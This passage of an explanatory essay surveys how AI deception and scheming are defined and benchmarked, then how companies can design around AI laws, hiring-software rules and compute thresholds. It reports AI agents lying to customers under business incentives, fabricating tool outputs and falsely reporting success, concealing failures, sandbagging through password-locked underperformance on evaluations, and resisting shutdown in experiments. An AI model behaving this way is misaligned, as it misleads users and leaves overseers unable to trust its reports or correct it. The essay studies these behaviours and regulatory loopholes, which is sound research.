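| Stopped clock | No | No | Possibly, against the shop | No | No |
| Bluff | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| True but misleading statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with significant harm | Yes |
| Existing false belief | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Flattering model | Arguably | Yes | If it affects a purchase | Unclear | Disputed |
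| Model with no view | Yes, if it aims at the sale | Yes | Yes | Only with significant harm | Yes |

Ward's definition is clearly wrong about the case of the existing false belief. The bot intends the sale, and the customer has a false belief about the car that the bot doesn't share, so the case meets all three conditions for deception. But the bot neither caused the belief nor knew about it. The obvious fix is to require that S intentionally caused the belief itself, as the philosophers' formula does, but that would also exclude a salesman who notices the customer's mistake and keeps quiet to close the deal.

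People disagree about whether the silent salesman deceives anyone. In 1984 the Federal Trade Commission considered the case of International Harvester, which had not properly warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt out of its tractors' tanks. The Commission held that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive.

Both research definitions correctly count a poker bluff as deception, because the bluffer is trying to create a false belief. But poker players have agreed to bluffing, so a law that imposed duties based on either definition would burden harmless games. The legal tests avoid this problem by requiring something more, such as a misled customer or significant harm.

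Whether the stopped clock should count as deceptive depends on what the definition is for. In a study of AI behavior, calling it deceptive would be an error, because the clock isn't trying to do anything. If the aim is to assign responsibility, it may be reasonable to hold the shop responsible for the clock, since the shop, unlike its customers, can repair it.

All four definitions can cover true but misleading statements, which a rule against false statements would miss. Starace and colleagues describe a text-based game in which an AI character was built to deceive other AI agents. It relied on misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of its successful deceptions, so a fact-checker would have missed almost all of them.

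Flattery is harder to classify. A chatbot that praises every plan doesn't act as though any particular plan is good, so it meets Ward's third condition. It is debatable whether the chatbot intends the user's reaction or only repeats a habit from training. The EU wording raises the same question of intent, because the developer rewarded popular answers and may never have chosen flattery as a technique. Someone who wants to protect users' judgment still has good reason to count flattery as deception, but it is weaker evidence for a researcher looking for models that would hide things from their makers.

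### How benchmarks count lies

A model can make a false statement because it is lying or because it is wrong, and a test that doesn't distinguish the two will give more knowledgeable models higher honesty scores. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated them in *The MASK Benchmark*. In each of 1,500 scenarios, they gave a model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement, and also asked it neutrally about the same fact several times. They counted the model's statement as a lie if it contradicted its consistent neutral answer. Their definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they built that intent into the scenarios and didn't test it separately.

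In March 2025, the lie rate among the ten models in the main list ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Newer models lie far less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic report, gives an honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

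However, the honesty score is one minus the lie rate, and neither an evasive answer nor the lack of a consistent belief counts as a lie. A model that answers every question with "some people say so" would score 100%. The heater bot's answers wouldn't count as lies either, because its neutral answers are inconsistent. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, yet no model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, so a careful reader can see the difference, but a model could still meet a minimum score set by a law or company policy by evading questions.

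*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar check to customer service. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 64 cases in which a customer is entitled to something, such as a refund, that the company would rather not provide. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the benchmark scores only the cases where that answer is correct. The model then deals with a simulated customer, with either a business incentive to deny the claim but no instruction to lie, or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and invent a reason.

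Across 18 models, the average rate of lying was about 24–25% under the incentive alone and 69% under instruction. GPT-5.5 never lied in either condition, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases without instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 9% to 88% with the least trusting customers. A single "deception rate" would not distinguish a model that lies when it has an incentive from one that lies when told to. The neutral question again keeps the heater bot from being counted as deceptive, although the researchers record how often models fail that question, and an unusual number of failures would look suspicious.

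Other researchers test for deception without trying to establish what a model believes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and music apps, and compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. One job was to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got a higher score for completing the task than the first.

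The jobs came in 477 versions, each with some pressure such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. Judged deception ranged from none of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues divide it into three kinds:

- falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts
- concealment, leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew
- equivocation, evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already seen

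Only concealment and equivocation require the agent to have known the truth. An agent that misread its own log and honestly reported the wrong result could therefore count as falsifying, which is the same problem as in the stopped clock example. The problem also arises in practice. In one job, GLM 5.3 FlashX made up the output of its tools, including reference numbers for returns that never happened, and then reported success. It may have been covering up a failure, or it may have treated its own invention as real. The judge found that this model had deceived the user in 66 runs, 65 of them through falsification.

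The difference hardly matters to a user waiting for a refund, so a behavioral definition works in that case. It matters more to someone trying to fix the model, because better tool use would solve the second problem but might not help with the first.

Shkolnikov tried to measure the missing element, whether a model favors a false answer because it will mislead someone. The first step was to rule out chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give a false answer while rating the true one higher. In tests on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, this happened in about one in five of the cases where the random choice could produce the false answer.

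In the main experiment, the model played a trader who had acted on an inside tip and had to report to a manager, Amy. In one version, Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial couldn't fool her. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This comparison is close to Ward's test of intention, because it fixes what the target believes and checks whether the behavior changes. But the result depended heavily on wording. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

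### What counts as scheming?

Scheming is a narrower concept than deception. Under the usual definition, an AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argued that researchers had this definition but no clear theory of what would count as evidence of scheming.

Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers recorded such signs without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his chimp signed and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting it. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the scheming research: too many anecdotes,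 too few control conditions, unclear theory, and language that assumes models have human-like minds.

Several of the examples are counterexamples to how researchers had applied the term "deception". In a study of whether models cheat at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as "hacking" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad move would look the same. In a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The model did so, but it could simply have been obeying the instruction.

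Summerfield and colleagues' best example concerns experiments in which researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, and then report that it sometimes resists. For comparison, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two desserts, although both cases have the same structure.

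A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized experiments accepted much of this, but replied that the need for controls depends on the claim. Controls are essential for showing that a model tends to misbehave, but matter less for showing that it can, provided the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident. And one failure, however contrived the scenario, refutes the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. The last point is right, and counterexample search relies on the same logic. But a single failure doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use, which is what many readers thought these studies showed.

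The two sides disagree more about whether to describe models as having beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The other side replies that users nearly always meet the same character, the default assistant, so its apparent beliefs and desires matter even if the underlying model has none. Another researcher added that nobody can define strategic deception without attributing beliefs to both parties. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that treating models as having beliefs is often useful, but harder than with people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models tend to respond to a description of a situation by role-playing.

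KnownLieBench addresses some of the 2025 complaints, since it has an honest control condition, a check on what the model knows and a version without an instruction to lie. It is strong evidence that some models lie when they have an incentive to. It doesn't show scheming, because the models were serving the company that deployed them.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for evidence outside the laboratory. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The incident count is useful as a warning sign but not as a count of schemes, because the label is much broader than scheming. It also covers behavior that is misaligned but open, or covert but not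 misaligned, so it can include an agent that openly deletes a user's files against instructions.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat a goal as misaligned if it conflicts with the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers. Under their definition, a chatbot that secretly cheats customers on its owner's orders is therefore not scheming, however elaborate its plan. That is the right result for researchers who worry about AI systems escaping human control, but a consumer-protection law that used the same definition would not cover the chatbot.

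## Which loopholes have been found in the categories of AI law?

A law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI, so a company can avoid the law by keeping its product outside that definition. Lawmakers who want to prevent this tend to write broad definitions, some of which even cover a sundial.

### Is a sundial artificial intelligence?

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Weitzel's 2025 survey in the *Wayne Law Review*, covers a hundred laws, strategies and international agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two of them don't define AI. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would include a sundial.

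A 2023 Australian government discussion paper defines AI as an "engineered system" that generates "predictive outputs" for human-defined objectives "without explicit programming", and that operates with "varying levels of automation". A sundial fits this definition. It is engineered, because its maker designed it using astronomy. It outputs the hour, which is a prediction in the sense that AI researchers use, an estimate of something unknown. People chose its objective, telling the time. Nobody programmed it, and its shadow moves without help. Other definitions require a system to "infer", and Weitzel argues that a sundial does this too, since it turns information about the angle of the sun into a new statement about the time.

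A loose definition does little harm in many of the hundred documents, because they are strategies or declarations that impose no duties, and nobody is going to regulate sundials anyway. It matters more in a binding law, because wording that covers sundials also covers ordinary software, and the makers of that software then have to rely on the regulator's common sense.

Thirty-six of the documents define AI by its resemblance to human abilities. Such definitions wrongly cover some simple programs, such as ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated a therapist. ELIZA's rules fit on a page and a half, yet it convinced many people that it was intelligent. These definitions would also wrongly exclude a powerful system whose abilities are unlike ours.

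### The EU's definition, condition by condition

The EU AI Act uses the most common definition. The table goes through the 2024 text, mostly with Weitzel's examples.

| Condition | A very simple thing that meets it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | A wristwatch | People working by hand |
| Designed for "varying levels of autonomy" | A program that displays a photo without the user choosing the color of each pixel | Perhaps a tool that someone directs at every step |
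| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | A program that never changes | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Has "explicit or implicit objectives" | A thermometer, made to show the temperature | Very little |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | A program that converts cups to liters, if "infers" is read loosely | Disputed |
| Outputs "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Almost anything with a display | Nothing, because the list only gives examples |
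| Outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments" | Any device that works | A machine that never does anything |

Weitzel thinks the condition about objectives could also exclude the systems that lawmakers fear most. He takes an implicit objective to be one that the explicit objective implies, so an AI system that had escaped human control and was pursuing unrelated aims would have neither kind. This is a good objection to an earlier definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Australia, Chile and Peru followed, because it referred to "human-defined objectives". It is less convincing against the EU's wording, which doesn't specify whose objectives they must be.

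The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "infers". One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, adds that inference "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Weitzel calls this incoherent because Alan Turing showed that a machine that only reads symbols on a tape, changes them and moves along the tape can carry out any computation if it has the right rules. On this argument, even the largest language model is basic data processing, repeated many times. But the same argument would rule out distinctions that people make easily, such as the one between a symphony and a doorbell chime, since both consist of single notes. Turing's result does show that nobody can find the boundary by looking at individual operations.

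The loose reading of "infers" also ignores the word "how". The Act's definition requires that a system infer how to generate outputs. A sundial's maker worked out how it would show the time, whereas a neural network learned its method from examples. Taking "how" into account therefore excludes the sundial and the cup converter. It may also exclude a neural network that stopped learning before it went on sale, because such a network applies a fixed method to each new input. The network is clearly covered only if "the input it receives" includes its training data.

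The recital also excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Weitzel says the definition covers Microsoft Word and the video game Minecraft. Minecraft probably falls under the exclusion for rules written by people, but Word's text prediction doesn't, because it relies on statistics.

In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which systems count as AI. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, they include machine learning and logic-based systems, and leave out classical statistical methods and some kinds of optimization. The blog objects that the guidelines sort systems by technique instead of by function. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which is almost what a single artificial neuron does. But the guidelines treat linear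 regression as traditional software and a large network of neurons as AI, without specifying where one becomes the other.

Laws often draw lines through gradual differences, so the missing boundary is not a serious problem in itself. The more serious problem is that a system's technique is a poor guide to the harm it can do. An exam board in the EU that assigned grades by an old statistical formula, as British regulators did in 2020, could argue that the formula wasn't AI, even though grading exams is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

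The blog's preferred approach is to regulate systems according to how far they can change their own behavior and act without supervision. Systems that score low on both would face few rules or none. The grading formula would score low on both, because it was fixed in advance and officials could review its results before releasing them. It is also a counterexample to the functional test.

### Three tiers of avoision

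In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian looked for ways around the whole Act. They included a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense. These are nearly the same tests as those in the fourth step of a counterexample search. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, so companies have a motive to look for loopholes. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue give them a reason to stay within the letter of the law.

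They sort the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act a company still faces if its strategy works.

| Tier | Result if it works | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act doesn't apply | Add a layer of people or of traditional software; keep the AI and its direct outputs outside the EU |
| Exemptions | All or some duties disappear | Present commercial work as research; release a product that is open-source mostly in name |
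| Categories | Lighter duties apply | Present a high-risk system as a general-purpose model; avoid the "systemic risk" label; pass the heaviest duties to another company |

A company could put a person between the AI and the outcome, then argue that the product falls outside the definition of an AI system because it is only partly "machine-based" and has no real autonomy. The system would only give advice, which the person could ignore, but people tend to over-rely on such advice, so the harm could be the same. The argument is hard to reconcile with the definition, which lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. Since a recommendation is advice to somebody, the drafters evidently meant to cover systems that leave the last step to a person.

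A layer of traditional software can hide AI more effectively. Yew and colleagues describe a system in which AI prepares data in advance and a simple program then looks it up. Suppose a lender uses machine learning to work out how many points each occupation and postcode should get, prints the results as a table and scores applicants from the table. No AI runs when a customer applies. The lender could say that it only follows rules, though people didn't "solely" define those rules. To that objection, it might answer that its managers had read the table and adopted it as policy.

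A foreign company could also try to avoid the Act by keeping its AI's output outside the EU. The Act applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI, so a company could send the output to an employee elsewhere, who makes a decision that affects someone in the EU. The drafters partly anticipated this and wrote in a recital that the Act should cover output "intended to be used in the Union", to prevent circumvention. The company would have to argue that it sent only a human decision to the EU.

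The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, but doesn't clearly limit the exemption to non-commercial research. A company could label a project as research while knowing that its data or models were likely to be used in products. Companies already use some research-only data sets commercially, a practice known as data laundering. Japan similarly used a scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

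Some other examples of research avoision are less persuasive. A company that keeps its findings secret, or uses research posts to keep talented people away from competitors, may undermine the EU's goals of open science and fair competition. But the exemption doesn't mention openness, and someone who thinks its purpose is to leave laboratories alone would see no mismatch.

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under its special transparency rules. It also exempts general-purpose models from some duties if their makers publish the weights and information about their architecture and use, unless the models pose systemic risk. A company could satisfy this wording with a model that is too expensive for anyone else to run, or withhold the safety tools that others would need to use it lawfully. Such open-washing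 threatens competition more than safety, because the exemption mostly excludes the riskiest systems.

Weitzel also points to the Act's ban on AI that tracks emotions at school or work, which has an exception for health and safety. He suggests that a single school shooting could widen the exception until little of the ban was left. A school could then monitor every pupil's face all day for signs of violence, and would also learn who was bored.

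The Act regulates high-risk AI systems more strictly than general-purpose models, and it counts education as a high-risk area. A company could therefore try to avoid the stricter rules by marketing a tutoring product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Yew and colleagues note that some companies already describe technology sold for education as "general-purpose", though this doesn't show that they do so to avoid the Act.

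General-purpose models with "systemic risk" face extra duties. Besides a threshold for computing power, the label depends on how well a model does on suitable tests. A company could choose tests on which its model does badly, or train the model to underperform unless someone enters a password. Researchers have shown that the second method works on existing models. Volkswagen has been suggested as a precedent because its cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. But Volkswagen broke the law, so its case is a better precedent for evasion than for avoision.

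Roles are the last category. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. But if a deployer changes the system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Providers therefore have a reason to state that purpose narrowly. The maker of a program that ranks documents could say it is for sorting reports. An employer that used it to rank job applications would then become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing how the program was built. Under the GDPR, Microsoft similarly argued that schools, as the "controllers" of their students' data, had to answer the students' questions about it.

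Deployers can also exploit the law's categories. They take on the provider's duties if they make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, so they have a reason to change its behavior with written instructions instead of further training. The instructions may have the same effect without changing the model itself.

Most of these strategies are hypotheses. The AI Act was new, so *Red Teaming AI Policy* found little documented avoision of it and relied on precedents from other fields and often other countries. Some of those earlier attempts fared badly in court. American defendants who claimed a research exemption from patent law while pursuing revenue lost their cases. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to photographs it processed on remote servers, and a court refused to dismiss the case. No court had interpreted the AI Act when the study appeared, and *Red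 Teaming AI Policy* acknowledges that judges may make some of the strategies unworkable. In a 2023 case involving the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court read a term broadly to stop companies from getting around a law.

### Where does a model end and a system begin?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties depend on whether its product is an AI model or an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model", and many of those 43 defined a model only by its relation to a system.

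They propose that, for neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this definition, the tutoring product is a system whatever its maker calls it, because pupils type questions into it and read the answers. The maker could still argue separately that the system has no particular purpose.

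The facial-recognition company Clearview AI used the ambiguity to defend a system trained on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated people's privacy, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of "embeddings", the strings of numbers that represent faces. Clearview was able to continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, differences between privacy laws mainly explain that result, so the case is evidence that companies make the argument but not that it succeeds.

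Courts can also use the distinction to assign blame. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that the components they had added led the model to produce the obscene content.

A system's outer boundary is just as hard to find, and no law or policy in Weitzel's survey defines "system". He imagines a high-risk app that hires outdoor workers and uses a weather app to decide how many it needs. If the system includes everything the hiring app needs, the makers of the weather app could be subject to rules on hiring, perhaps without knowing that the hiring app exists. If the boundary is narrow, a company could move the sensitive part of its product into a separate program.

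### New York's law on hiring software

The best evidence of how companies behave under such a definition comes from New York City. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants.

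A tool falls under the law if it produces a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's consumer department then issued a rule that gives this phrase three possible meanings:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
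- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people

The rule is clearer than the statute but easier to avoid. An employer can avoid it by giving the software's score and the interview equal weight, so that the score doesn't count for more than any other criterion. In ordinary English, a score that counts for half of a decision still "substantially assists" it.

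Two scores can have equal weight but unequal influence on a ranking. Suppose an employer adds the interviewers' score to the software's score, each out of 10. If interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8, while the software's scores range from 1 to 10, the software's scores determine almost every ranking. An inspector could argue that the software overrules the interviewers, but would need the company's records to prove it.

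The rule also seems not to cover software that searches online profiles and selects people to invite to apply, because it defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, points out that the law can cover one company but not another that uses identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Some vendors want other laws to work similarly. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy*, the recruiting-software company Workday has promoted AI policies that apply only if the AI is a "controlling" factor in a decision.

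### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, and several of them are lawful, so a missing document doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

| Possible reason | Lawful? |
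|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | Yes |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Not if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Yes, if it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Not if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but thinks publication too risky | No |
| It sends notices by email or post | Yes, but the audit summary must still be online |
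| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly |

Employers can also lawfully use the tool less. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some had begun to avoid such tools altogether. When an employer publishes no audit, an applicant can't tell whether it has dropped its software, is secretly using it illegally, or has lowered the weight of the software's score to stay outside the rule, which is the avoision that a counterexample search would predict. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could measure how many employers visibly complied, but not how many broke the law.

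The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret for the same reason. An audit reports an "impact ratio", the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. In an example from the City of New York, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, yet nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

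Employers would have had a reason not to publish their audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. A later search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports by early November 2024. Some more employers had published by then, but still nobody knows how many were required to.

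The city's enforcement didn't fill the gap. It depended on complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary of the findings posted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

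Reviewing the same 32 companies as the city, the state auditors found 17 possible violations where the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The difference suggests that the city missed a good deal of ordinary non-compliance, which rewording the law would not fix. But to confirm any of the 17, an investigator would have to establish that the company used such a tool and how much weight its managers gave the score.

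## Why can numerical thresholds be designed around?

Regulators can rarely measure danger directly, so they set limits on something that tends to rise with it and is easier to count, such as the computation used to train a model or the speed of a chip. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a test such as whether an employer gives a software score "more weight" than an interview, which lawyers can dispute for years. But it also gives anyone who wants to avoid the duties an exact target. A product just below the limit can do nearly everything that one just above it can, and its maker is free to improve whatever the limit doesn't measure.

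### A model just below the line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

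The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the model takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

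which is 10% under the line. Its developer gives up very little by stopping there. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's error on test text by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that anyone can detect with confidence. That much extra would take this model to 1.03 × 10^25, so models on opposite sides of the line can be almost indistinguishable.

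Developers also estimate their own training compute. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider may use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30%. It could report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, though it has to document its assumptions.

The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them for each token. According to its developer's technical report, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6 × 10^25 for a dense model of the same size trained on the same data. The dense model would probably be more capable, but by much less than the difference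 in compute suggests.

### More capability for the same count

The Commission's guidelines close several obvious gaps. Providers have to count the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training on specialized data, and for training any existing models whose weights they build into the new one. They also have to count the compute used to generate any training text that came from another model and that they keep private, including samples they discarded. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower the total by using lower-precision numbers.

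But the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the parent in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a parent with 500 billion parameters and keeps it in-house. The parent generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 10^24 operations. A student with 100 billion parameters trains on that text, which takes another 6 × 10^23. The student's official total is 1.6 × 10^24, less than a fifth of the threshold, although the student learned from a model well above the threshold.

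The company could reduce the total further by publishing the text, because the guidelines also exclude publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission excludes such data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but a company knows which text its own model wrote.

The compute saved by distillation depends on the models. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They recommend that regulators account for savings of up to a factor of ten. They also estimate that developers can save 20–76% by enlarging a model they have already trained instead of starting again. The EU includes the original model's training compute in the total, but that total is still lower than for an equally good model trained from scratch.

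A developer can also spend more compute when people use the model, for instance by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold with American and British schemes and found that none of them attached any duty to this compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it is run with 10,000 times as much compute.

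This substitution has limits. The same work points out that a model about as good as GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, because getting past each plateau takes a lot of research. The cost also recurs with every answer, which would make a chatbot with millions of users too expensive to run. It matters less to someone who needs only one answer, such as a way into a bank's computers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy use of inference compute. Since developers now routinely train models to reason at length, the lower threshold would soon apply to most models.

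Several companies can also share the training. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) describes a rule in the guidelines under which a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a second firm added 2.5 × 10^24 operations to the 9 × 10^24 model, the total would pass 10^25, but the second firm would have used only 28% of the original compute. By that test alone, it would not be a provider, and the first firm would have stopped below the threshold.

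Counting every small addition of compute would also cause problems, because people have published tens of thousands of modified versions of popular open models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when its total compute, across all rounds, exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. They acknowledge a counterexample, a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of its original training compute.

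### The lines in American states

The first American threshold, 10^26 operations, came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047. An early draft of that bill also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This wording would have covered a good distilled model, but applying it would have required comparing the models' performance, and the legislature dropped it. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he questioned whether the cost and number of computations were the right basis for regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26.

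| Law | Training compute | Further condition | What the law says about counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Includes fine-tuning and private synthetic data; the guidelines leave out a distillation parent's training |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
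| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Adds models distilled from a covered model at a cost above $5 million |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators had passed has a distillation clause that addresses the student model directly, but a developer could stay under the clause's cost threshold by distilling for $4.9 million.

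Fixed thresholds also go out of date in both directions. As methods improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based regulation. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models rise above the threshold. About 20 models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens more were expected to do so within months. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) described a revision as tentatively scheduled for 2026, but in September Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

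### Chips made for the export rules

The best-documented case of designing to a limit involves US controls on selling AI chips to China, because both the rules and the chips' specifications are public. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on the department's scale of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. The limits were close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second.

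By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. The rule covered only chips that satisfied both conditions, so Nvidia changed the one that mattered less to its customers. The company said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. DeepSeek later reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connection did not prevent the kind of training the controls were meant to hinder.

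In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on connection speed and relied on "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

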